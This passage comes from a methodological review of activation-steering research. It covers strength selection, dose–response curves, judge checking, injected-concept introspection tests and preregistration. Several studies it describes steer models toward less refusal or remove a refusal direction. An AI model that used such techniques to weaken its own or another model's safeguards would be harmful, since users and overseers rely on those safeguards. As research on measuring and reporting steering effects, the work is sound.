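With α = 4, a token that looks toxic might get a gate of 0.9 and a push of 3.6, while a harmless one gets a gate of 0.05 and a push of 0.2. In the researchers' tests, this reduced toxicity with less harm to the model's other abilities than steering everything equally. But the formula still includes the global α. They describe it as optional because the gate could absorb it, but leaving it out is the same as setting it to 1. They also offer a threshold for skipping layers where the classifier is inaccurate. Earlier methods they review have similar settings, such as a cut-off for whether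 to steer at all.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, reduce the strength when an activation already points the desired way. Their formula multiplies the push by

1 / (1 + e^(2kc))

where c is the cosine similarity between the activation and the desired direction, and k sets how sharply the strength responds. With k = 5, the multiplier is 0.12 at c = 0.2 and 0.88 at c = −0.2. With k = 1, the same two activations get 0.40 and 0.60, so the choice of k matters a good deal. A second gate compares each prompt with a set of reference prompts and weakens or stops the steering when the prompt is too unlike the examples behind the vector. In tests on four models, the method improved the target behaviours in nearly every setting and largely preserved performance on general knowledge and mathematics, which several competing methods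 had damaged.

Heyman and Vandeputte got their idea from prompting, after finding that an instruction to be sycophantic changed a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a function to predict that pattern from the activations, and at matched coherence it beat a constant push at the same layer. A global α still multiplies the whole pattern. The judge also has a larger role here, because its trait scores are used during training to measure how strong each example is. Any bias in the judge can therefore affect the method itself as well as its evaluation.

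All three methods leave at least one number for a person to set. But a mistake in α does less harm to inputs that needed no steering, and part of the choice becomes easier to check. A researcher can use labelled examples to measure how often a gate fails to open on toxic text or opens on recipes, without judging any steered text. The researcher still has to choose how strongly to steer once the gate is open, which is the original problem.

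### Reading to check the judge

*AxBench* prints some sample answers with their ratings. In one, the researchers asked a model to explain natural selection while steering it strongly toward positive sentiment. The model wrote about sunshine, laughter and a picnic instead. The sample's heading correctly describes the answer as fluent but irrelevant, but its ratings are 0 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, nearly the opposite of what they should be. The previous sample has the same three ratings, which make more sense there, so this may be a copying error in the paper or a mistake by the judge. Either way, a reader can notice the problem in seconds by looking at the answer but could not find it in an average over thousands of answers.

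Checking a judge takes far less reading than comparing two strengths. If a fifth of the outputs that the judge passed have the same fault, a random sample of 15 will include at least one example 96% of the time. OpenAI's researchers similarly read a set of high-scoring responses from each model they called misaligned, to confirm that most of the responses were misaligned. Reading high-scoring outputs catches those the judge should have failed, but someone also has to read low-scoring outputs to find any it should have passed, such as a politely worded refusal.

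The choice of samples matters as much as their number. *Steering LLMs?* prints randomly picked examples to show that the *AxBench* scoring has no obvious flaws, but the researchers chose strengths that would make the effect visible. Random examples at the strength the search selected would test the scoring more directly, and readers can run that test because the researchers released every output.

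If the reading reveals a fault, the researcher should correct the judge's instructions and rescore the tuning outputs from every strength. Adjusting α until the samples look better would mean choosing it from a handful of outputs.

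## What does the whole curve show that one setting hides?

Once a judge has scored the outputs at every strength, a researcher can publish all the scores instead of only the best one. Plotting the scores against strength gives a dose–response curve, a tool that steering research borrows from pharmacology. The curve usually shows why two researchers who test the same vector at different strengths can reach opposite conclusions.

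### Midpoint and ceiling

Many dose–response curves are S-shaped, and four numbers describe them: the baseline response, the ceiling (where a higher dose adds nothing), the midpoint (the dose that gives half the full effect), and the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a researcher steers a model toward politeness in short chats and in long emails. No answer is polite without steering, and the ceiling is 80% for both, but the midpoint m is 4 for chats and 8 for emails. If both curves follow 80% × α² / (α² + m²), the researcher gets these results:

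| α | Polite chats | Polite emails | Emails divided by chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 5% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 64% | 40% | 0.63 |
| 16 | 75% | 64% | 0.85 |
| 32 | 79% | 75% | 0.96 |

The whole curve shows that the vector needs twice the strength in emails to have the same effect as in chats. Someone who tested only α = 2 would report that it works more than three times as well in chats, while testing only α = 32 would show almost no difference.

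Some curves have no useful midpoint. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered one model toward five traits and found curves of three different shapes. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, and higher ones produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, and no new behaviour replaced it. Neither the vector's length nor the accuracy of the probe it came from predicted the curve's shape, so the researchers could find it only by testing the whole range of strengths.

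*Genesis Steering* is a good example of how to publish such results. It lists the judged rate for each vector at every even-numbered dose on five benchmarks, with the standard error and the shares of degenerate and off-topic responses, so readers can tell a real decline in the rate from one caused by broken text.

### From chat to agents

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole curves to find out how a vector tuned in ordinary chat works in an agent, a model that calls tools over several turns. An earlier version of the paper used a single strength for each model and divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. It described models with a ratio above 1 as amplifying the steering and those below 1 as weakening it.

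The new version covers eight combinations of model and direction, which Pinto calls cells, over six models. In some cells the vector made the model refuse more requests, and in others fewer. Each cell used the same 200 requests in chat and in an agent format with dummy tools that always returned the same results. The score measured whether the model gave a coherent refusal. To fit a curve, Pinto required at least five strengths in each setting, spanning at least a fourfold range around the midpoint. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves in the earlier project's data met this standard.

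| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent as share of chat | Range of the old ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | 0.91 to 2.01 |
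| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | added later |
| OLMo-2-7B, more refusal | 16.7 | 37.1 | excluded | excluded |
| Starling-7B, less refusal | 7.3 | 6.9 | excluded | excluded |

In all five cells where Pinto recalculated the old ratio, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Whether a model "amplified" steering therefore depended on the strength at which it was measured. Different baselines can produce this result. If refusals rise from 0% to 80% in chat and from 10% to 80% in the agent, the increases at the ceiling are 80 and 70 points, an agent-to-chat ratio of 0.88. The ratio can still be well above 1 at low strengths if the agent reaches the midpoint of its rise at a lower strength than chat does.

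Similar ratios can also hide opposite changes. When both models were steered toward refusal, Llama had a ratio of 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of 1.04 at a strength of 53. But Llama's midpoint was higher in the agent than in chat, while Qwen's was lower.

The fitted ceilings in chat and in the agent differed by at most 0.013 in the six usable cells, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the settings differed mainly in the strength needed. Activation size doesn't explain that difference. In the five cells Pinto checked, activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent, which made the same α relatively stronger. That should lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's rose. The agent format may not be responsible for the whole shift, because the chat prompt also included an instruction that encouraged compliance and the agent prompt left it out.

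The evidence that midpoints fall is stronger than the evidence that they rise. Four cells in three models had clear decreases, but only one usable cell, Llama, had a clear increase. Two of Pinto's registrations specified a stricter rule that leaves out the highest strengths. Under that rule, Llama's shift is 1.35, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.59, so it may be zero.

### A large shift made of broken text

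Pinto ran at least five random vectors of matching size in every cell, at every strength and in both settings, to check how far the curves could be trusted. Above some strength, the real vector may separate the chat results from the agent results no better than random vectors do. Pinto excluded any cell whose midpoint was above that strength, which removed Starling and one of the two OLMo cells.

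The OLMo cell seemed to show the largest increase in the study, with the fitted midpoint rising from 16.7 to 37.1. In the agent, its refusal score rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, but only 23% of the agent's answers were coherent at 30, and only 2 of 200 were at 43. The fitting program fitted the fall as the main trend and put the midpoint in the middle of it. When Pinto instead measured the midpoint as the strength where the response crossed one half, it had moved down by 3.6. Because the two methods disagree on the direction of the shift, Pinto treats it as unknown. Someone who saw only the fitted midpoints would have taken this cell as the best evidence that agents need stronger steering.

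Pinto did not use the random vectors to correct the curves. When he subtracted their effect as an extra check, the conclusions stayed the same in five of the eight cells. In the other OLMo cell, the decrease grew from 5.5 to 8.3 under one method, and a stricter method could not estimate it. Pinto had also registered a rule that a vector must beat random ones in chat before its cell could enter the study, but the code never applied it. Applying the rule afterwards removes one cell, which is not among the five with clear shifts.

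### Errors in the study's own record

Pinto tried to predict the shifts from activations before generating any text. The predictor ranked the first four models correctly, and the ranking was still correct when a fifth was added. Before steering Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a forecast that its midpoint would be higher in the agent than in chat, and that the rise would be larger than Llama's after adjusting for scale. Gemma's midpoint instead fell to 62% of its chat value. The correct rankings had been weak evidence, since a predictor would rank four models correctly by chance one time in 24, and a researcher who tries several predictors is more likely to find one that does.

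The main score was also flawed, because it still correlated with answer length even though Pinto called it "length-controlled". Answers in chat and in the agent may differ in length, so this could have moved the midpoints. When Pinto applied the same correction to both settings and refitted the curves, the direction of the shift stayed the same in all five cells tested.

An autonomous AI research system wrote the study's registrations, built its tools and ran its experiments, while Pinto chose the questions and decided what to claim. The registrations contained 299 decision rules, each with named outcomes, and Pinto had a program compare those names with everything the analysis code could output. For two rules in a completed study, the code could produce none of the registered outcomes, so no result could have confirmed or refuted either prediction. Pinto added the missing code and both predictions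 came out right, but by then the data were known. An earlier version of the program had found nothing wrong because it matched names too loosely.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

A curve varies only the strength. Pinto also varied the response level used to define the midpoint, the mathematical form of the curve, the range of strengths fitted and the score, giving 56 specifications. At least 93% of them gave the same direction of shift in every usable cell, compared with only 25% in the collapsed OLMo cell. The size of the shift was much less certain, varying by up to a factor of three with the form of the curve, so Pinto makes claims about direction but not size.

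Reporting the whole curve is a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method in psychology. Researchers can process the same raw data into many different datasets, and each can give a different result. Steegen and colleagues therefore recommend analyzing all the reasonable datasets and publishing the whole set of results.

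Someone still has to decide which specifications are reasonable. Suppose a researcher tests a politeness vector under 24 specifications. Twelve drop incoherent outputs before scoring, and all twelve show an improvement. The other twelve count incoherent outputs as failures, and eight show an improvement. In total, 20 of the 24 specifications show an improvement, or 83%. If the researcher adds twelve more variants that drop incoherent outputs and also show an improvement, the figure rises to 89% with no new data. If a critic objects that users receive the incoherent outputs too, only the second group counts, and the figure is 67%.

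In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask what follows if some of the choices that researchers regard as arbitrary are not. In Pinto's Llama cell, for example, whether the increase is statistically clear depends on whether the fit includes the highest strengths. That choice should depend on whether the measurements at those strengths are valid, which can't be established by counting specifications.

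A researcher can also add or omit specifications to get a preferred result. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes having a group of researchers choose the specifications instead. This makes it harder for one person to bias the selection, but a group can share a mistaken habit, such as dropping broken outputs.

### Do models notice concepts injected into their activations?

Strength can also determine whether a model appears to have an ability at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether Claude models notice when someone steers them. Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its activations on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

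Lindsey built vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry", and injected them at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout each model, with 50 trials per combination. To succeed, a model had to answer coherently, say that it noticed a thought and name the right concept. It also had to report noticing the thought before it mentioned the word, because steered models tend to talk about the concept anyway and could otherwise infer the injection from their own text.

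Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. At low strengths it typically reported nothing unusual. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, about equally well. At high strengths the injected concept dominated the output, and a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". A study that tested only a weak injection or only a strong one could have concluded that the model can't notice injections.

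The 20% is the best result from many combinations, each with a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it is probably somewhat too high. But selection can't explain the whole effect. Without an injection, the production models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials. With an injection, a slightly reworded prompt gave a similar rate of 18% over 50 trials. Lindsey also prints striking examples and says they are cherry-picked, meaning that their prompts and strengths were not random.

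To test whether injection simply makes a model say yes more often, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of yes answers did not rise. Random vectors had to match the length of a concept vector at strength 8 before the model detected any, and at that length it detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

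### What the replications found

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 and 50 trials without injection, so the true false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

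Their choice of strengths makes these detection rates look better, because they selected strengths by the result they were measuring. They kept a strength only if the model reported an injection in at least 25% of coherent answers at the best layer. For Llama, this left strengths 7 to 10 out of the 3 to 11 they had tried, though an appendix shows the weaker ones. They also required only 5% of answers to be coherent at each layer, so a detection rate could be based on about 41 of the 821 answers at one strength.

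The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 14% of coherent answers, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially with injection at later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and that continued steering then pushes some guesses toward the right word.

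They also used controls that resembled the original prompt more closely than Lindsey's did. In one, the steered model was given a conversation with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. It had no evidence either way, but at many layers it answered yes about as often as when it was asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel that it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts more often than it made these claims, so the effect remains at that setting. But ordinary factual questions, which both studies used as a control, did not reveal this bias toward answering yes.

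In small models, a bias toward saying yes may explain the entire rise in yes answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the injection question with factual questions whose answer is no, and found that a stronger injection made the model more likely to say yes in general, but no more sensitive to injections. For such a model, a rising dose–response curve would look like improving detection even though detection had not improved.

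*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate a model's sensitivity to injections from its readiness to say yes. It converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first to get d′, the index that Braun and colleagues applied to activations. A model that reports 20% of injections with 1% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.5, while a model that says yes 42% of the time with or without injection has a d′ of zero.

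The second case is close to a real one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B, before its chat training, reported 40% to 42% of injections at strengths up to 4, but also reported an injection in 42% of trials that had none. After chat training, the false alarms disappeared, and the model detected 10.8% of injections at a strength of 2. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

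That sixfold increase was measured at a single strength, 2. The researchers chose it because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths, but the ordinary model did best at 4. Part of the gap may therefore come from the altered model having a lower midpoint, as in the politeness example. The paper plots both models at four strengths, so readers can compare them at their best strengths.

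The prompt matters as well. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected 0.3% of injections with the original prompt and 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A full sweep of strengths with the original prompt could have missed most of this ability.

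*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the yes-or-no question by asking three open models which of ten positions in the prompt had received an injection. The researchers set the injection strength as a fraction of the original activation's size and calibrated the task on different tokens from those in the test. All three models scored above the 10% expected from guessing, and a tendency to say yes could not have raised their scores.

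## What does preregistration add, and where does it fall short?

A preregistration is a dated record of a study's hypotheses, settings and pass criteria, made before the researchers see the data. A separate test set prevents lucky tuning choices from inflating the final score, but readers still have to trust that the researchers ran the test only once and didn't change their definition of success afterwards. With a preregistration, readers can compare the paper with the original plan.

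Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that 97% of the studies in one large replication project had originally reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other psychology studies. Less selective reporting would produce that pattern, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

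### What a plan has to fix

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can make in experiments on AI agents. They fall into seven groups: the model, the agent's tools and environment, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. They range from obvious choices, such as the wording of a prompt, to ones that are easy to overlook, such as how often to retry a failed response or how many tokens the model may use in each condition.

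To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate toward it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment. The measured effect ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. In people it is typically 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human pattern and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

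In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers have to give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge's version and instructions, the rules for excluding responses, the main outcome and the criterion for success. They also have to separate confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones, disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. The template is for experiments that only prompt models, so researchers who use steering also have to specify in advance the method for constructing the vector, the layer, the token positions, and either the strength or a rule for choosing it.

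### A specimen

This is a short plan for the politeness example, with invented numbers:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Pilot work | About 60 outputs read at five strengths, on 12 messages that appear in none of the sets below |
| Vector | Average activation over 200 polite replies minus the average over 200 rude ones, at layer 14 |
| Steering | Add the vector at every token of the answer; temperature 0.7; at most 300 tokens |
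| Strength | Try 0% to 20% of the typical activation size, in steps of 2 points, on 100 tuning messages. Take the strength with the most answers that are both polite and coherent. If others come within 3 points of it, take the weakest of them. If that is zero, stop and report that no strength worked |
| Test prompts | 300 other messages, in a file that stays closed until the strength is final |
| Judge | A named model version with the attached instructions. Before the test, two people grade 60 tuning outputs without seeing the strengths. If the judge agrees with them on fewer than 85%, rewrite its instructions and rescore all the tuning outputs |
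| Exclusions | None. Refusals and broken text count as failures |
| Controls | The unsteered model and 19 random vectors of the same size |
| Pass criteria | The 95% interval for the rise in successes lies wholly above 10 points; the vector beats all 19 random ones; accuracy on MMLU falls by no more than 2 points |
| Stopping rule | Run the test once. Repeat it only after a technical failure that produced no scores. Try no other strength |

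The preregistered plan specifies the rule for choosing the intervention strength α, so two people with the same tuning scores would pick the same value. It doesn't specify the value itself because nobody knows it yet.

Suppose steering raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. With 300 messages, the 95% interval for the rise is about 12 to 28 points, so the vector meets the first criterion. If the rate rises only to 55%, the interval is about 7 to 23 points, and the vector fails that criterion even though the rate rose by 15 points. A vector no better than a random one would beat all 19 random vectors only one time in 20.

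Raj uses the same kind of rule to choose layer and strength. Once the setting is selected, the intervention stays fixed. On the held-out data, the lower end of the interval for the behavioural gain must be above zero, and the lower end for each protected ability must not show a loss greater than a preset limit. Raj adds, "Failure never triggers reselection." The requirement for abilities is strict, because a small test set gives wide intervals, which can make a harmless setting fail.

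A plan should also allow for the possibility that no setting qualifies. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when a reasoning model can safely stop early, the researchers fixed three sets of requirements in advance and promised not to relax them. No stopping rule met the most conservative set, and they reported that as a finding.

### Sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a large preregistered steering study of a specific mistake, in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation and does everything else correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a single minus where a plus belonged.

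They studied five open models on two tasks, 4×4 matrix determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass criteria, and kept 2,253 cases from new problems for the final tests. They committed each model's plan to git, which records successive versions of files, before scoring any of that model's held-out cases. They could restart a test after a crash, but not because they disliked the result.

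The direction d comes from the model's own output weights. Agarwal and colleagues took the weights that produce the score for the minus token, subtracted the ones for the plus token, and rescaled the result to length 1. They then changed the output of two late layers at the position just before the sign:

h ← h − α(h·d)d

Here h·d measures how far the layer's output points toward minus. If it is 4, α = 1 changes it to 0, α = 2 to −4 and α = 3 to −8. A given α therefore means the same thing in every model, unlike the raw coefficients in most steering papers.

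Agarwal and colleagues ran all the models at strengths (α) of 1, 2 and 3 and published the results for each, without selecting a best one. The registered criterion for Gemma and Mistral included a minimum share of changed signs at α = 3, while for Llama and Qwen it was a shift away from the written sign that grew with each increase in α. Picking the best α therefore can't have inflated the results. But in four of the models the share of changed signs was still rising at 3, so the share reported there partly reflects where the range ended.

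The table shows the held-out results at α = 3.

| Model | Wrong minus signs changed, determinants | Wrong minus signs changed, integration | Correct minus signs broken, determinants | Correct plus signs broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 | 74 of 76 | 0 of 54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 | 53 of 90 | 26 of 32 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 | 70 of 93 | 6 of 45 |
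| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 49 of 123 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-4-14B | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 | 2 of 137 | 1 of 12 |

In the most striking result, the intervention changed 13 of Llama's 14 errors. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 99%, and on the discovery cases the intervention changed 8 of 12. It also broke nearly all of Llama's correct minus signs in the determinants. Because it suppresses minus signs whether they are right or wrong, it would be useless for correcting the model's mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues say so and report the damage alongside the successes.

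Random directions of the same size changed the sign in one of 4,215 tests on errors and in none of 5,100 tests on correct answers. This rules out general disturbance as the cause. This control was easy to beat, though, because the steering direction came from the output weights of the same two tokens whose scores determined whether a sign had changed.

Steering mostly failed on Phi, even though its sign decisions were concentrated in late layers at least as clearly as in the other models. On determinants, the wrong sign typically led the right one by 17.8 logits in Phi, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Steering at α = 3 cut that lead roughly in half, which almost never changed the sign. About fifteen layers contributed to the lead, and the researchers steered only two. In exploratory runs on the discovery cases, they raised α to 12 at a single layer and changed 29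 of 40 integration errors. Phi's direction therefore works, but at a strength that Agarwal and colleagues describe as overpowering the model.

All these results come from replaying solutions the models had already written and checking which sign scored higher at one position. At high strengths, freely generated solutions often ended without a readable answer, so the researchers couldn't score many of them.

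### How to read 23 passes out of 29

Agarwal and colleagues registered six predictions per model, for example that the model's late layers determine the sign, and that steering changes errors but steering in a random direction doesn't. They withdrew one prediction for Gemma before measuring anything, which left 29. Of those, 23 passed, five missed narrowly and one failed outright, and they reported all six misses.

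The number of passes counts how many registered predictions held, not how often steering worked. For Phi, the registered prediction was that steering would change no more than 10% of signs, so the steering check passed because steering failed. For Gemma, the prediction was that steering would change at least 5% of signs. A result of 7% would therefore have counted as steering working in Gemma but not working in Phi. Readers need to see the criteria to interpret the passes, and the paper prints them.

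One of the 23 passes is a steering test on Llama that the researchers added after freezing the plan and labelled exploratory. The 13 of 14 result isn't among the 29 checks, because Llama's scorecard covers only determinants. The researchers had a separate plan for Llama's integration tests, which met 11 of 12 criteria.

Four of the misses came from Gemma. The plan for Gemma named layers 55 and 58, but the held-out cases pointed to layers 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues kept the planned layers for the scorecard and accepted the misses. For the steering test, however, the paper is inconsistent about how the layers were chosen. One appendix describes 58 and 60 as fixed on discovery data, while another describes them as identified from held-out data. If the second account is right, the test cases influenced the choice of layers for Gemma's steering results. A reader could hardly have noticed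 this without a written plan to compare with the methods.

### Two studies with failed predictions

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied how confident language models are in their answers when a user pushes back. Before generating any text, Tran registered two predictions for the case where the user argues for a wrong answer. The first was that a probe on the model's activations would be better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether its next answer was correct. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise while the probe's estimate would not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17.

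Without the registration, Tran could easily have presented the fall in stated confidence as the original hypothesis, since it seems natural for a model to become less sure when someone disagrees with it. That explanation would have been wrong, because stated confidence also fell when the user agreed. In later tests, the fall appeared on all six datasets for Qwen2.5-7B but not consistently in any other model family. Tran reports that neither prediction held and labels everything except two later preregistered studies as exploratory.

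In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) registered a prediction about the geometry of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy measures how much a set of reference directions rotates when carried around a small loop, and so how curved the space is there. Richards predicted more holonomy on planes spanned by two active features than on planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, and set 25% as the smallest difference that would count as material.

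The result was the opposite of the prediction. Over 390 text passages, planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy, with a 95% interval from 14% to 36% less. Because the predicted direction and the threshold were on record, Richards couldn't quietly present the reversal as a successful prediction.

Under the preregistered plan, Richards called a prediction falsified if the whole interval lay below the 25% threshold, so even a small but reliable effect in the predicted direction would have counted as falsified. One secondary prediction was falsified under this rule with an interval of about −20% to +4%, which is compatible with no effect. The plan also couldn't explain the reversal. In a later check, distortion in how the directions moved around the loop accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference, so the measure may have captured more than rotation.

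### Exploration and cheap pilot runs

A common objection to preregistration is that researchers can't plan exploration in advance, because they often find the interesting behaviour, and the strength at which it appears, by trying things. Vaccaro replies that they can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory, and that a plan can include stages. For example, a researcher might commit to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%. In a steering study, they might commit to doubling the range of strengths if none of them changes the behaviour on the tuning prompts.

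Such fallbacks are useful because researchers often run into conditions they didn't foresee. Richards had registered a check on whether the measured points were unusually far from the model's normal activations, but the check needed far more than 390 activations to work in a 2,304-dimensional space. The plan named a simpler measure for that case, so Richards didn't have to choose one after seeing the results.

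The choice of selection rule can decide which method wins. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a model that runs the same layers repeatedly should stop. In a registered development test, neither of the new methods beat the best existing one by the required 0.02, so the researchers ended that phase. They had also found that one new method was 0.024 behind under the registered selection rule but 0.053 ahead under another. They didn't claim a win under the second rule, and instead registered a new study with a single test on data they had kept sealed.

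Another objection is that researchers can run a cheap experiment many times and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro cites economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because nothing else limits the search, and that the template requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs. Researchers may still leave some out, either dishonestly or because they forgot them. Automatic logs would solve only the problem of forgotten runs.

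Test prompts give better protection if the researcher could not have used them earlier, for instance because a colleague wrote them after the registration. Agarwal and colleagues included the held-out cases in the same commits as their plans, so they already had the test data, and readers must trust that they hadn't scored it. Some teams use software to restrict access to the test data. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that learn from fluid flows, used code that opened three of the sealed test sets only if the plan was committed and unmodified. In the study of looped models, the program created a permanent marker just before it read the test set, and the marker blocked any second run. These locks prevent accidents and moments of weakness, but a researcher who controls the computer can get around them.

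Published code lets anyone rerun an AI experiment, which some researchers argue is enough, but Vaccaro points out that it reproduces only the final version, without the prompts, models and settings that the experimenters tried and dropped.

### How much a date proves

In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for preregistration when language technology researchers rarely discussed it. They wrote preregistration questions for different kinds of studies and favoured registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) considers whether to make preregistration compulsory. It draws on a similar debate in epidemiology, another field in which researchers mostly analyse data instead of running trials. The comparison is useful because a preregistration date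 proves less when the data already exist and the researcher may have seen them.

The 2023 paper defines preregistration as a time-stamped entry on a public platform. Many recent AI studies use the word more loosely. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* openly defines it as a plan that the researchers fixed and hashed in their own repository without depositing it in an outside registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. It can prove that a plan hasn't changed since someone else saw the hash, but not when the researcher wrote it. A git commit's date comes from the author's own computer, and the author can alter it.

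Registering the plan with an outside registry solves this and takes a few minutes. Pushing the commit to a public server before the test also gives some independent evidence that the plan came first. Richards deposited the full record in Zenodo, a public archive, but that record includes the results, so the deposit preserves the plan without showing that it was written before the test.

Even a local record is better than none, because it stops researchers from misremembering what they planned. These records vary in quality. Agarwal and colleagues' plan for Mistral still has "DRAFT" in its header, as do two of the three plans for *Readable Is Not Steerable*. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers recorded to the second when they froze the plan, on 26 October 2026. They fixed the hypotheses, the margins, the stopping rules and the rule for admitting benchmarks,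 and required a separate set of records after any repair that changed the requests, parsing or scoring. These studies show that some AI researchers now preregister, but not how many do.

### When the registered measure is wrong

A preregistration can lock in a bad measure. It can even contain rules that no result could satisfy, as Pinto found when he audited his own. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicts between their stored knowledge and the text they are given, froze its system and scoring before a single test run. Its main prediction failed on one dataset (a difference of −1.2 points) and held on another (+6.8). The researchers later found that their rule for matching answers had been too lenient, and they discarded both results. Their decision is more credible because they discarded the success along with the failure. Still, a researcher who can reject a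 measure after seeing the scores regains much of the freedom that preregistration was meant to remove.

Tran's registered scoring rule marked an answer correct if it contained the right name, so "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" counted as correct when the right answer was Hopper. In one of the later preregistered studies, Tran also had an LLM judge score the answers, and required the judge to meet a minimum standard of accuracy. The judge did not meet it, so the flawed rule remained the main measure.

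The choice of labels could decide whether a prediction held. Tran had predicted that models would correct fewer than 15% of persistent errors unless the user's message contained an answer. When a message invited Llama-3-8B to try again without suggesting an answer, it corrected 15 of 160 errors under the registered rule, or 9.4%. Under labels from the judge and a second model that reread the disputed answers, it corrected 24, or exactly 15%, which breaks the prediction. But in nine of those 24 cases, the original answer was already correct under the new labels. When Tran also used the new labels to identify the original errors, the figure was 15 of 149, or 10.1%. Tran kept the registered verdict and published the other two counts beside it.
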